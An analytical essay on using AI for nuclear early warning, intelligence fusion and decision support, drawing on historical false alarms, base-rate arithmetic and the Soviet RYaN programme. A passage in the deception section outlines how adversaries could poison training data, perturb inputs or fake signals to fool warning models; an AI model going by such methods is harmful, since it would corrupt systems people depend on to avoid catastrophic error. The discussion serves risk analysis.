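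That last figure comes from nine suborbital launches, which the procedure sampled repeatedly. Every example was a real rocket, so the test could not show whether the program would mistake sunlight for one. Dichter thought sparse data was the program's main problem. When a launch follows an unusual path, the collection has no close match, so the program relies on distant ones and makes more mistakes.

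Studies that simulate their data report better scores. *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch*, a master's thesis from Auburn University, identified every missile in its test set of simulated flights. Resch trained a neural network on simulated infrared signatures to help an interceptor distinguish a warhead from the booster parts and debris around it. In 90 scenarios, the network found the warhead 97% of the time and mistook something else for a warhead 5% of the time. But simulated test flights come from the same equations as the training flights, so a perfect score mainly shows that the program has learned the simulator. Lopez (2026), in a thesis on early-warning satellites, uses a somewhat harder test by simulating what a network of sensors would measure.

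*Rocket Launch Detection with Smartphone Audio and Transfer Learning* uses a different kind of real data. It reports detecting launches from phones 10 to 70 km away with 97% accuracy and a false-positive rate under 1%, which is impressive for a phone network. But a 1% false-positive rate applied to the Space Force's 6,500 monthly tracks would still produce about 65 false alarms a month.

None of these tests uses live data from a nuclear warning network to measure how often a trained classifier would report an attack that was not happening or miss a real one. If a government has run such a test, it has kept the results secret.

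### Would a better classifier have stopped the false alarms?

Past false alarms offer another way to judge the claim. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, suggests three ways to make warnings more accurate with AI. AI could remove false tracks, compare a suspected launch with known infrared signatures, and spot faulty sensors from unusual patterns in their readings. Four well-known incidents show how much each might have helped.

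On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers somehow transferred its data to the live warning display. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. According to Robert Gates's account, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that 250 missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. A minute before he planned to call President Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without Carter aboard. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD took three minutes to recognise and correct the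 error.

After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), the general in charge of NORAD, reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Even a good classifier would probably have given the test data a high score, because they were meant to look like a Soviet attack. The comparison with the sensors exposed the mistake, and the remedy was to build a separate site for testing.

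Shortly before 2:30 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. A faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts had caused the false warning. NORAD tested those lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in the space for the number of missiles, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. The false attack appeared again on 6 June, when NORAD ran the same set-up to find the cause.

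Hart and Goldwater write that officers rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different figures. The satellites and the submarine-warning radar sent their data straight to each command post as well as through NORAD, so officers could check the display against that data. A program trained to notice unusual patterns might have flagged the random twos, but NORAD solved the problem with ordinary error checks and a different format for the test messages. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 as preventable. In 1985 the GAO testified that a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures had caused the false warnings, and that the repairs had cost more than $16 million.

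On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Tension was high, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes American plans to deploy new missiles in Europe and a NATO exercise that worried Moscow. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, distrusted the satellites, and noted that the ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database attributes the alarm to sunlight reflected off cloud tops and says the program was later changed to filter out such signals.

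The software had mistaken a reflection for a rocket, so a better classifier is the obvious remedy, but it would have needed examples of such reflections, which a new satellite system had had little time to collect. Petrov's main argument, that a real attack was unlikely to be so small, also did not come from the infrared data. Engineers could write it into software as a rule, but this would make the system slower to recognise a real attack with a few missiles.

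On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian rocket launched to study the Northern Lights, and Russia went on high alert, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive. By the usual account, Norway had announced the launch in advance but the notice never reached the radar crew, and the alarm ended when tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The radar had correctly detected a rocket, and a classifier might have recognised it as a research rocket sooner if it had been trained on similar ones. But this rocket was larger than those Norway usually launched, and Dichter found that errors become more likely when a launch has no close match in the data. Passing the notice on to the radar crew would have been more reliable and would not have required AI.

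Two alarms from the same period support the case for better software more strongly than the better-known ones of 1979 and 1980. On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar in Oregon detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call and later wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 a Soviet submarine crew fired four missiles in training, and the range of possible impact points for one included the United States. Software that matched the October object with known orbits, or narrowed the March impact estimate, would have addressed the cause of the alarm. The GAO thought alarms of this kind could recur because nobody can build a system that covers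 every exception.

Better classification would have prevented some false alarms but not others. In both 1979 and 1980, people recognized the false alarm because they could compare the processed warning with readings that had reached them by another route. New software could make that comparison easier or remove it.

### What an alarm is worth

An illustrative calculation, not based on any real system, shows why the separate route matters so much. Suppose that one in every 100,000 events a warning system examines is a real attack, and that its sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm for one in 1,000 harmless events. Over 100,000 events, the sensor will almost certainly catch the real attack, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms. An alarm therefore means only about a 1% chance of attack.

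*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical study of systems that search for rare targets, gives the general rule that an alarm is a good reason to act only if the expected number of false alarms is much smaller than the expected number of real targets found. The example has 100 false alarms for one attack, so it is far from meeting this condition. The table gives the result for this sensor and for several ways of improving it.

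| Arrangement | False alarms in 100,000 events | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | about 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 10 | about 9% |
| Two independent sensors, both giving the alarm | 0.1 | about 91% |
| Two sensors, where the second errs half the time when the first does | 50 | about 2% |
| The same pair after both cut their false alarms tenfold | 5 | about 16% |

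Cutting false alarms tenfold makes an alarm about nine times as informative. Adding a second sensor that errs independently helps far more, even if it has the same modest accuracy as the original, because it would wrongly confirm only one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. Dual phenomenology, the pairing of satellites with radar, relies on this principle.

Almost all of that gain disappears if the two sensors tend to make the same mistakes. This could happen if one model interpreted both the infrared and the radar data, if developers trained two models on the same flawed simulations, or if the radar's software received the satellite's result and gave it too much weight. In the last row of the table, the new software makes each sensor ten times better, but the sensors' errors are correlated. An alarm from both then means a 16% chance of attack, compared with 91% for the old independent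 pair. To match the old pair, the new sensors could share an error no more than once in every 100 false alarms.

Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a Pentagon request for software that would combine video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified intelligence into one picture and issue "confidence-scored alerts", preferably within two seconds. The request covers space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear warning. According to the request, existing tools struggle to separate objects close together. That is a good reason to combine sensors, since one sensor may distinguish objects that another blurs together. The arithmetic is not a reason to avoid this, provided that officers can also see separate infrared and radar results that have not passed through the same model. Those separate results will provide less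 protection as commanders rely more on the combined score.

Confidence scores can also mislead when missiles are much rarer in practice than in the training data. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and false tracks, to give it plenty of examples of both. In that mix, nine out of ten tracks that it scores at 0.9 are missiles. The Space Force's figures show 1,200 false tracks for every real one, and at that ratio a track scored at 0.9 has less than a 1% chance of being a missile. Developers can correct for this if they know the true proportions. They know them roughly for missile launches, but nobody knows them for nuclear attacks.

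The proportions also change with politics. If a crisis raised the chance that an event was an attack from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a single alarm from the original sensor would mean about a 50% chance of attack. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have had far worse results during serious tension with Moscow. Agahi makes a similar point about AI, which may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a threat. An officer has to supply that context, and to do so properly must know whether the software has already counted it.

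### Scarce data, new missiles and deception

Supporters of AI in early warning mostly argue that it would give leaders more time. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, debated the question with Paul Scharre, who had led the group that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. She argued that every minute officers spend working out what is happening leaves the president a minute less, so computers should recognise the patterns and calculate the flight paths if they can do it faster (Breaking Defense, *ChatNC3*). Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, also expects better detection to give leaders more time and reduce close calls. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, agrees that the extra time could help leaders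 de-escalate.

AI would probably save less time than its advocates suggest. On Blair's schedule, the satellites send their data at minute 1 and the warning teams report at minute 4. Software that classified a plume instantly could save at most three minutes, less if people checked its answer, and would not shorten the wait for radar. Reducing false tracks might help more than the extra speed, since officers would be less tired and better able to judge the tracks that remain.

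Scharre's main objection was about data. "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" he asked, and added that AI systems fail when they meet something outside their training. This objection still applies to small, specialised programs, and a program that sorts infrared tracks under severe time limits would probably be one. It no longer applies to all AI, because the general-purpose models of 2026 solve many problems unlike any they were trained on.

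A classifier does not need examples of nuclear war to recognise a missile. A rocket's plume looks the same whatever warhead it carries, and missile tests and conventional wars provide real launches every month. But nobody has recorded a mass attack, with hundreds of plumes at once, jammed links and damaged satellites. Some errors in a mass attack would not matter, since a program that missed 50 of 500 missiles would still leave no doubt that an attack was under way. It would be much more dangerous for the program to mistake an unfamiliar event for an attack, or to miss a small strike amid heavy interference.

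Peacetime data could also mislead a classifier without its developers noticing. Tests usually take place at known ranges, so a program might learn to treat launches from those areas as harmless, which would be unreliable in a war. Messmer thinks the gap between peacetime and crisis data is one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Scharre's worst case was a program that worked well through years of peace and then failed in its first crisis, after officers had stopped questioning it. Messmer also points to the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop.

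Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data and making sure that the warning system still works if the AI fails. Keeping the older software running in parallel is the more dependable safeguard, because its errors are likely to differ from those of a neural network. Networks trained on different data would share fewer mistakes than copies of one network, but none would have been trained on data from a real attack, and they could all fail together in one.

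New missiles raise a similar problem. Hruby and Miller note that there is little flight data on hypersonic weapons for machine learning to use. They think that synthetic data, which developers could generate from design information and flight models, cannot replace large amounts of real data. The program would also have to predict a path that may change. Its prediction improves the longer it tracks the missile, but less time is then left to act. Hruby and Miller still expect AI to be useful here, because tracking such weapons will probably take many more satellites than people could monitor unaided.

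Developers could at least design a classifier to flag tracks it cannot match. Dichter's program assigns every new track to one of its known classes, but it also calculates how far the track lies from the nearest stored launch. A track with no close match could go to an analyst with the label "unknown". That would be safer than a confident guess, though it would leave the hardest cases to people when they had the least time.

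Hruby and Miller go further and write that a well-trained system might distinguish nuclear from conventional warheads better and faster than people can. It seems unlikely that a system could do this from launch data, because some missiles can carry either kind of warhead, and neither the plume nor the flight path would show which one was on board.

Deception is a different kind of problem because an adversary chooses when and how the errors happen. Hruby and Miller describe how an attacker could put misleading examples into the training data, make small changes to the input that cause a model to misread it, or hide a launch by altering the signals on their way to the command centre. They also describe how a third party might send fake signals or images of an incoming missile attack as a diversion. Hruby and Miller want developers to test against such attacks before putting any AI into a nuclear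 system, and to keep checking it afterwards, but they found in 2021 that the methods for this were at a very early stage. Even without tampering, an opponent has some influence over the training data, since it decides how its own missiles fly in tests.

Defenders can reply that an enemy could also try to fool hand-written rules, and that a published or stolen rule would be easier to evade than a network whose workings nobody can read. Physical sensors also make deception harder, because a decoy that gives off heat like a rocket would still have to produce a matching radar track. This protection lasts as long as the heat and radar data are analyzed separately. If one model processed both, an attacker who found its weakness would have to fool only that model, and the table's figure for shared errors might then be closer to 100 percent than to 50 percent.

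In 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers, who had coped well with stray data, would have recognised a real attack that came just after it, while they were still looking for the fault. An enemy could create that confusion on purpose. One of the better uses for a classifier may be to keep assessing the raw tracks while people trace the error. It would have to run on separate equipment, with its own feed from the sensors, or the same fault could corrupt its answers.

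## Understanding the situation before and during a crisis

Satellites detect an attack only after the missiles launch, which leaves leaders half an hour at most to respond. Signs of a coming attack might appear much earlier. Soviet planners of the 1970s, for example, expected a political crisis to lead to a conventional war and then a nuclear one. Strategic warning is the intelligence work of looking for such signs in the days or weeks before an attack.

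The term "strategic warning" is used loosely. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote a handbook on warning, defined it as an assessment that an enemy has decided, or probably decided, to use force (quoted in Proctor 2024, *The Warning Renaissance*, published by the US National Intelligence University). On this view, detecting missiles in flight is tactical warning. A 2011 Strategic Command instruction defines strategic warning as notice, probably from intelligence sources, that an enemy may be about to start hostilities, which could come minutes or days ahead. Peter Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, points out that this mixes two jobs. Saltini and colleagues also count launch-detection satellites and radars as strategic warning. Here the term covers only the signs that come before a launch.

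Launch detection concerns a physical event that radar can check within minutes, while strategic warning is partly about intentions. A satellite image may show that missile launchers have left their garrison, but the crews might be preparing to fire, showing resolve or training. The leader who commands them may not have decided what to do, and better software does not remove that uncertainty. A 1992 task force for the director of central intelligence wrote that analysts cannot easily anticipate decisions that foreign leaders have not yet made.

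### From images to a briefing

AI could help first by searching through intelligence. Image-recognition programs can scan satellite pictures for launchers, aircraft or fuel trucks, while language software can transcribe and translate intercepted messages and pick out the relevant ones. In July 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, described a military experiment that used AI in this way. According to The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he said software was now checking, within minutes, satellite images that an analyst might never have looked at.

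The next step is to detect unusual activity, which requires a record of normal activity. VanHerck gave the example of a car park near a site of interest. Software counts the cars over a long period, calculates the average, and triggers an alert when the count changes by more than a set limit. Detecting the change does not require understanding why the cars are there. Officers can then point another sensor, such as an imaging satellite, at the site.

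Merging the sources, known as fusion, is harder. A program has to match a unit named in an intercepted message to the one in a satellite image, and link both to a foreign ministry's statement about the same exercise. It must also detect when two reports come from the same original source. Otherwise a rumour that reaches headquarters through two agencies will look confirmed.

Finally, a language model could condense the merged material into a short briefing for staff, who might ask it follow-up questions. This step removes most of the detail, and if 200 pages of reports become one page, readers depend on the model's selection of what to keep.

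### The case for a fuller picture

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can read, so material often goes unread unless a machine reads it. VanHerck, NORTHCOM's commander, said AI had given "days of advanced warning" in an experiment involving a threat to supply routes such as the Panama Canal. Defense One's *AI Gives 'Days of Advanced' Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) reports that in some instances the experiment cut the commander's decision cycle from days to minutes. These are a commander's claims about a staged exercise, and the press accounts give no figure for false alerts. Still, few would dispute that software can look at more images than people can.

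In ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials argue for using AI in nuclear command. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, thinks a frontier model might combine intelligence faster than people do, and perhaps more accurately. He says even a few minutes would matter because the president could use them to decide whether to wait. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He would bar AI only from the decision to use nuclear weapons.

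A fuller picture could also prevent a war by showing that an alarming event is harmless. The best historical example is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, argues that Soviet commanders never mistook it for a real attack, partly because they were well informed. A Soviet general recalled that the Soviets listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. East German military intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance.

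The American side had a poorer understanding of the situation. During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. General Leonard Perroots, the head of US Air Force intelligence in Europe, saw too little evidence to justify raising the American alert, and the situation did not escalate. In *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the officers had made the right choice "out of instinct, not informed guidance". The report also describes officials who could not match secret American military activity with the Soviet activity that might have been a response to it.

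Software could now compare a log of a government's own exercises, patrols and cyber operations with the adversary's movements and show, for example, that the adversary's alert began a few hours after a bomber flight. This may be the most valuable contribution AI could make to awareness in a crisis, because a government that sees an adversary reacting to its behaviour has a reason to pause that behaviour. The obstacle is partly bureaucratic, since commanders would have to give the software data on operations they now keep secret from most of their own analysts.

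### What happened with RYaN

The Soviet Union tried a systematic approach to strategic warning during the same period. RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was a KGB programme to give early notice of a Western first strike. The documents suggest that two different efforts shared the name and that only one clearly produced a score, although people often describe RYaN as a computer that scored signs of an attack.

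| | Model of relative power | Catalogue of attack signs |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | American advisory board report, 1990 | East German secret police (Stasi) files |
| What it measured | Soviet economic, military and political strength against America's | Western behaviour that might precede an attack |
| Inputs | 40,000 weighted items | 292 indicators, of which the Stasi covered 226 to some degree by 1986 |
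| Output | A score, with the United States fixed at 100 | Regular reports, with no known weights or tipping point |

The advisory board dates the power model to the mid-1970s and says the KGB began running it in 1979. About 200 employees entered new data, and the Politburo reportedly received results once a month. The model's designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at a score of 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

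The KGB model's number was supposed to warn of a first strike, but it did not measure American intentions. The KGB assumed that the United States might attack if it became much stronger than the Soviet Union, and set the model's thresholds on that basis. The data included the Soviet budget, labour pool and currency reserves, so a worsening Soviet economy could move the number closer to the danger line without any change in Washington's plans. The model could not test the assumption because every result depended on it.

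*Forecasting Nuclear War* by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, a collection of translated files published by the Wilson Center, describes a catalogue of signs ranging from the location of senior officials to activity in the White House car park. KGB officers in London also had to watch blood banks and the heads of churches and banks. Some signs made sense, such as the two planes agents found from which a president could command a nuclear war. Others, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact would have prepared.

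The way the KGB gathered reports made matters worse. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, Moscow told its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Headquarters then became alarmed by the reports and asked for more, which Gordievsky called a "vicious circle". The reports left out the officers' doubts, so an analyst in Moscow saw only a growing number of warnings from many capitals, all prompted by the same instruction.

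Soviet and East German agents inside NATO's headquarters knew that its crisis procedures were meant to warn of an attack by the Warsaw Pact. This should have been reassuring, but the two intelligence services decided that NATO could also use the procedures for an attack of its own. Reports for the programme continued until April 1989, well into the thaw between Moscow and Washington.

The panel also found that American agencies had unintentionally made the problem worse. The FBI noted that some American double-agent operations had passed the Soviets material that could be read as showing plans for a pre-emptive attack.

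Historians still disagree about how much any of this affected Soviet leaders. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, spoke of a "real risk of the outbreak of war", and concludes that senior Soviet figures feared, to varying degrees, a first strike under cover of the 1983 exercises. Miles argues that intelligence professionals did not take RYaN seriously and that in the autumn of 1983 it was still with a KGB research institute. The advisory board thought the fear was real, but it could not say how much the computer model influenced the Politburo's thinking and found no link between the model and military plans. It suspected that leaders trained as engineers would have been inclined to trust a number. Both sides may be partly right, because officers who listened to NATO's radio traffic could know that NATO was only conducting an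 exercise while elderly leaders in Moscow worried about losing the arms race.

RYaN shows how a warning system can collect more and more information without getting any better at telling whether the threat is real, but it is not evidence that a computer nearly started a war.

### Lessons for a modern indicator model

Today's software can learn what is normal from years of daily images, an advantage the KGB lacked. Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that the Soviet and East German services ever solved the problem of false positives, but a modern developer could run a model over every large exercise of the past twenty years and count how often it predicted an attack that never came. Nobody can measure how often the model would miss a nuclear attack, because there are no examples to test it on.

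Tracking more indicators tends to produce more false alarms. If each of the 226 indicators the Stasi covered had a 1% chance of looking abnormal on an ordinary day, there would be about two false alarms a day and nearly 70 a month. A system that watched thousands of places would need far stricter limits on what counts as abnormal, and would then miss some of the small changes it was meant to find.

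Exercises cause a more serious error because they produce many signs at once. The 1983 manoeuvres included an airlift of 16,000 American troops on radio-silent flights, staff in protective gear and a new format for nuclear release messages, all of which resembled entries in the KGB's catalogue. Suppose ten signs are each three times as likely before an attack as at other times, and the chance of an attack is one in 100,000. A program that treats the signs as separate evidence multiplies the odds by three ten times and gets a 37% chance of attack. If a single exercise caused all ten signs, they count as roughly one piece of evidence, and the chance is about 3 in 100,000. The program therefore needs a model of exercises as well as a model of attacks.

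The vicious circle could also return in automated form. It is sensible for officers to use VanHerck's alerts to decide where to look more closely, but closer inspection of a site nearly always turns up something odd. If each oddity raised the site's score and each higher score sent more sensors there, the system's own inspections would drive the score up. One remedy is to inspect some unflagged sites at random, with the same care, so that analysts know how much oddity to expect. Another is to record reports of finding nothing, which Moscow had given its officers little reason to send.

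The American failure of the period suggests a different use for AI. In 1984 two US intelligence estimates stated flatly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the evidence did not support such certainty and that analysts had explained away awkward facts. It wanted them to set out each main interpretation in full and estimate both its likelihood and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Even if fear was the less likely explanation for Soviet behaviour, ignoring it would have been the most dangerous mistake.

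A language model could help with this by drafting the best case for several interpretations in the time an analyst takes to write one. Warning specialists say their job is to consider what is possible, not just what is most probable. Relying on a program that returns only its most likely answer would repeat the 1984 mistake, so users would have to ask it for alternatives.

### Shanahan and false confidence

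In a September 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, accepts that AI could make nuclear rivalries more stable by improving early warning and awareness, tracking adversaries' systems more consistently, and helping to verify arms control agreements. But he warns that the ability to find submarines and mobile missiles reliably could make those rivalries less stable. His overall judgement that the risks probably outweigh the benefits applies to AI that greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in them, not to better warning as such.

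His main fear, false confidence in what leaders are told, could come true in several ways. Errors from a flawed or manipulated model could spread between connected systems. People under stress might trust the results too much. And much of the software would be outside nuclear command, in conventional weapons, surveillance systems and ordinary staff work, so officials advising a president might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading.

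An image program used for conventional targeting might mislabel a convoy. An analyst's assistant software could then include the label in a regional summary, and a staff officer could copy a sentence from the summary into a briefing on nuclear options. Each person in the chain would have read something that looked finished. Shanahan writes that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. He wants governments to trace these routes in advance, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

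Shanahan offers no case in which this has happened, and people can be falsely confident without a machine, as they were in the 1984 estimates. He acknowledges in a note that dismissing a machine's contribution in favour of gut instinct could be equally disastrous. He also wrote that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's statement to Congress six months earlier, which, according to Saltini and colleagues, called AI "central" to modernising NC3. If anything, Cotton's statement makes Shanahan's concern more pressing.

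Shanahan fears forged recordings of leaders and disinformation aimed at the indicators that warning analysts watch. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire answers that AI can also detect forgeries, and that it is unclear which side will gain more. Vaddi thinks scholars may have paid a little too much attention to cyber risks, given how limited AI's role in nuclear decision support still is. His argument will weaken as that role grows.

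The disclosure rule is worth having but would do little alone. If most intelligence reports came to involve a language model somewhere, readers would learn almost nothing from a label disclosing it. An officer would need to know which statements came from a model and be able to open the original message or image behind each one.

### How far to trust a machine's summary

Shanahan judged the language models of 2025 "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since, and of the three criticisms, brittleness is the most likely to be out of date. But it is still hard to tell why a model left out one report and kept another.

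Public evidence on AI in intelligence work is limited given how quickly it is being adopted, and the closest research concerns cyber investigations and open sources. The July 2026 review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* distinguishes drafted reports from verified intelligence, in which a reader can trace every claim to a source, the stated confidence matches how often such claims prove right, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has checked for errors and hostile material. None of the studies reviewed shows a language model system fully meeting that standard. One study tested models on three stages of an analyst's work and found that they could produce structured drafts when sorting alerts and searching for more information, but none wrote reports of acceptable quality on complex questions such as who was behind an attack.

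This does not prove that current models cannot do the work, because the studies are older than the review and a missing demonstration is different from a failed one. But the weakness matters for nuclear warning, where the whole question is often who did something and why. The title of *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), an evaluation of model-written situation reports against human ones, describes another danger, which is that a summary can cover every expected heading and still contain statements that its sources do not support.

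No public error rate exists for summaries of nuclear intelligence, but it would have to be very low to keep false statements rare. If a briefing contains 40 statements and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole briefing has about a 67% chance of being free of errors. A staff that received 50 such briefings a day would read about 20 false statements. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance of an error-free briefing rises to 96%, but the staff would still read about two false statements a day. Omissions would add to these errors, and they are harder to catch because there is no sentence to check.

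Human analysts make mistakes too, and they leave most of the material unread. A fair test would give people and software the same reports from a past crisis, with some forged or duplicated items added, and compare what each got wrong and missed. It should also include analysts working with the software, since that is how governments intend to use it.

Analysts need to check the sources for a claim when the software first adds it to the shared picture of the situation. By the time a president hears the claim, several other judgements may already depend on it, and anyone is unlikely to reread a summary once missiles are in the air.

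## Supporting the decision

Leaders who understand what is happening still have to choose a response, possibly several times. Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, think a nuclear war would most probably grow out of a regional conventional one. Their study, from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, lists five decisions leaders could face: whether to send nuclear signals such as raising an alert, whether to use a few weapons, how to answer an enemy who has done so, whether to widen the strikes, and whether to fight an all-out war. Analysts normally need days, weeks or months to develop and refine military options. Software connected to live intelligence could generate options that fit the situation as it changes, and allies could use shared simulations to reach agreement.

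### What the tools would do

Proposals for decision support cover four kinds of work, which differ in how far anyone could check the software's answer.

| Use | A question staff might ask | How they could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing options | Which of these strikes would cause the fewest civilian deaths? | Repeat the calculation with other assumptions |
| Checking a plan | Do two bombers need the same refuelling aircraft at the same time? | Look at the schedule |
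| Modelling an adversary | How would Beijing react to losing a naval base? | Only partly, by testing the model on past crises |
| Mapping escalation | Which moves could lead from here to nuclear use, or to a ceasefire? | Judge whether each step is plausible |

Checking plans is the easiest use of AI to defend. A planner can confirm a clash over a refuelling aircraft in minutes once the software flags it, rather than having to look for it by hand while tired. Planners could do much of this checking in peacetime, since Durkalec and colleagues expect even short-notice operations to rely partly on plans made in advance.

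Modelling an adversary is much harder, because the foreign leader may not have decided what to do. Most of the dispute over decision support is about that task and escalation mapping, which traces the sequences of moves that could lead toward or away from nuclear use.

### Forecasts and maps

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has published a short and unusually concrete argument for using AI in forecasting. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) rules out giving AI authority over military action or the choice of targets. But he argues that American planners in a war with China would need to know how far they could go before Beijing used nuclear weapons. He proposes a model of Chinese decision-making built from profiles of individual leaders, China's likely aims and forces, and how much each side has at stake.

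In his illustration, the United States destroys a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. After a Chinese nuclear attack, a commander could use the model to find which American response was most likely to end the war and which was most likely to provoke all-out war, but would treat the answer as "a single input".

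Planners already make guesses of this kind, often in words such as "unlikely". A stated 12% chance of nuclear retaliation, the sum of Peters's last two figures, is harder to ignore. Peters concludes that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

The argument depends on that "if", and Peters does not explain how anyone would check it. A forecaster's 10% estimates are reliable if the events happen about one time in ten. There are few cases of anyone destroying a major base of a nuclear-armed state, and none in which that state responded with a nuclear weapon. Peters calls these contingencies "largely unprecedented". Staff could test the model on conventional crises, but good results might not carry over to nuclear ones. Human experts have no track record on the question either, so the lack of data is a reason to distrust a precise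 estimate from either a person or a model.

Leo Keay writes that his simulations are meant to explore possible conflicts and should not be judged by how well they predict. He describes them in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a 2026 essay for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. He gives a language model a library of doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, makes it weigh escalation against restraint, and runs each conflict hundreds of times under varying conditions. His scenarios include a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider one in 2035 that also involves Russia.

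In these simulations, a side tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the regional conventional war, well before its survival was in doubt. The strikes were usually limited, and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Keay imagines future systems resembling a national security staff, with one model mapping escalation, another estimating military effects, and others analyzing the adversary's perceptions or ways to end the war. Such a system could examine millions of scenarios, while people now manage a handful.

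A map of this kind can be useful even if nobody knows how likely each path is. Suppose one simulated war turns nuclear because an American strike destroys a radar that served both China's conventional and its nuclear forces. Planners can judge that step for themselves and take the radar off the target list. But when Keay reports that first use "tends" to come at a certain point, or that decisive victories are rare, he is describing how often things happened in the simulation, which is evidence about real wars only if the model behaves like real governments. He says his tabletop exercises and his own analysis led to the same conclusion about first use. But he had also given the model lessons from wargames, which may partly explain the agreement.

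Running more simulations does not solve this. If 10 of 100 simulated wars turn nuclear, the usual 95% margin of error runs from about 5% to 18%. With a million runs and the same 10% rate, the margin shrinks to less than a tenth of a percentage point. The extra runs give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves but no more information about what Beijing would do. Even so, a briefing slide that said "10.0%, from one million simulations" would look far more authoritative.

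### Who gets the saved minutes

A hypothetical example based on Blair's schedule shows who might gain the "decision space" that officials promise. Suppose software cuts two minutes from the assessment of a Russian attack, so the president's briefing ends by minute 8 instead of minute 10. The missiles still land at the same time, and the ground radars still deliver their data between minutes 10 and 15.

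| | Blair's schedule | The president gets the two minutes | The command gets the two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing ends | minute 10 | minute 8 | minute 8 |
| President must choose by | minute 17 | minute 17 | minute 15 |
| Time to deliberate | 7 minutes | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Time between the last radar update and the choice | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | none |
| Last land-based missile leaves its silo | minute 27 | minute 27 | minute 25 |

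Any extra time the president gets comes before radar data has arrived. It allows a longer conversation, perhaps with one more adviser or about what else has happened that day, but it provides no new evidence from the sensors.

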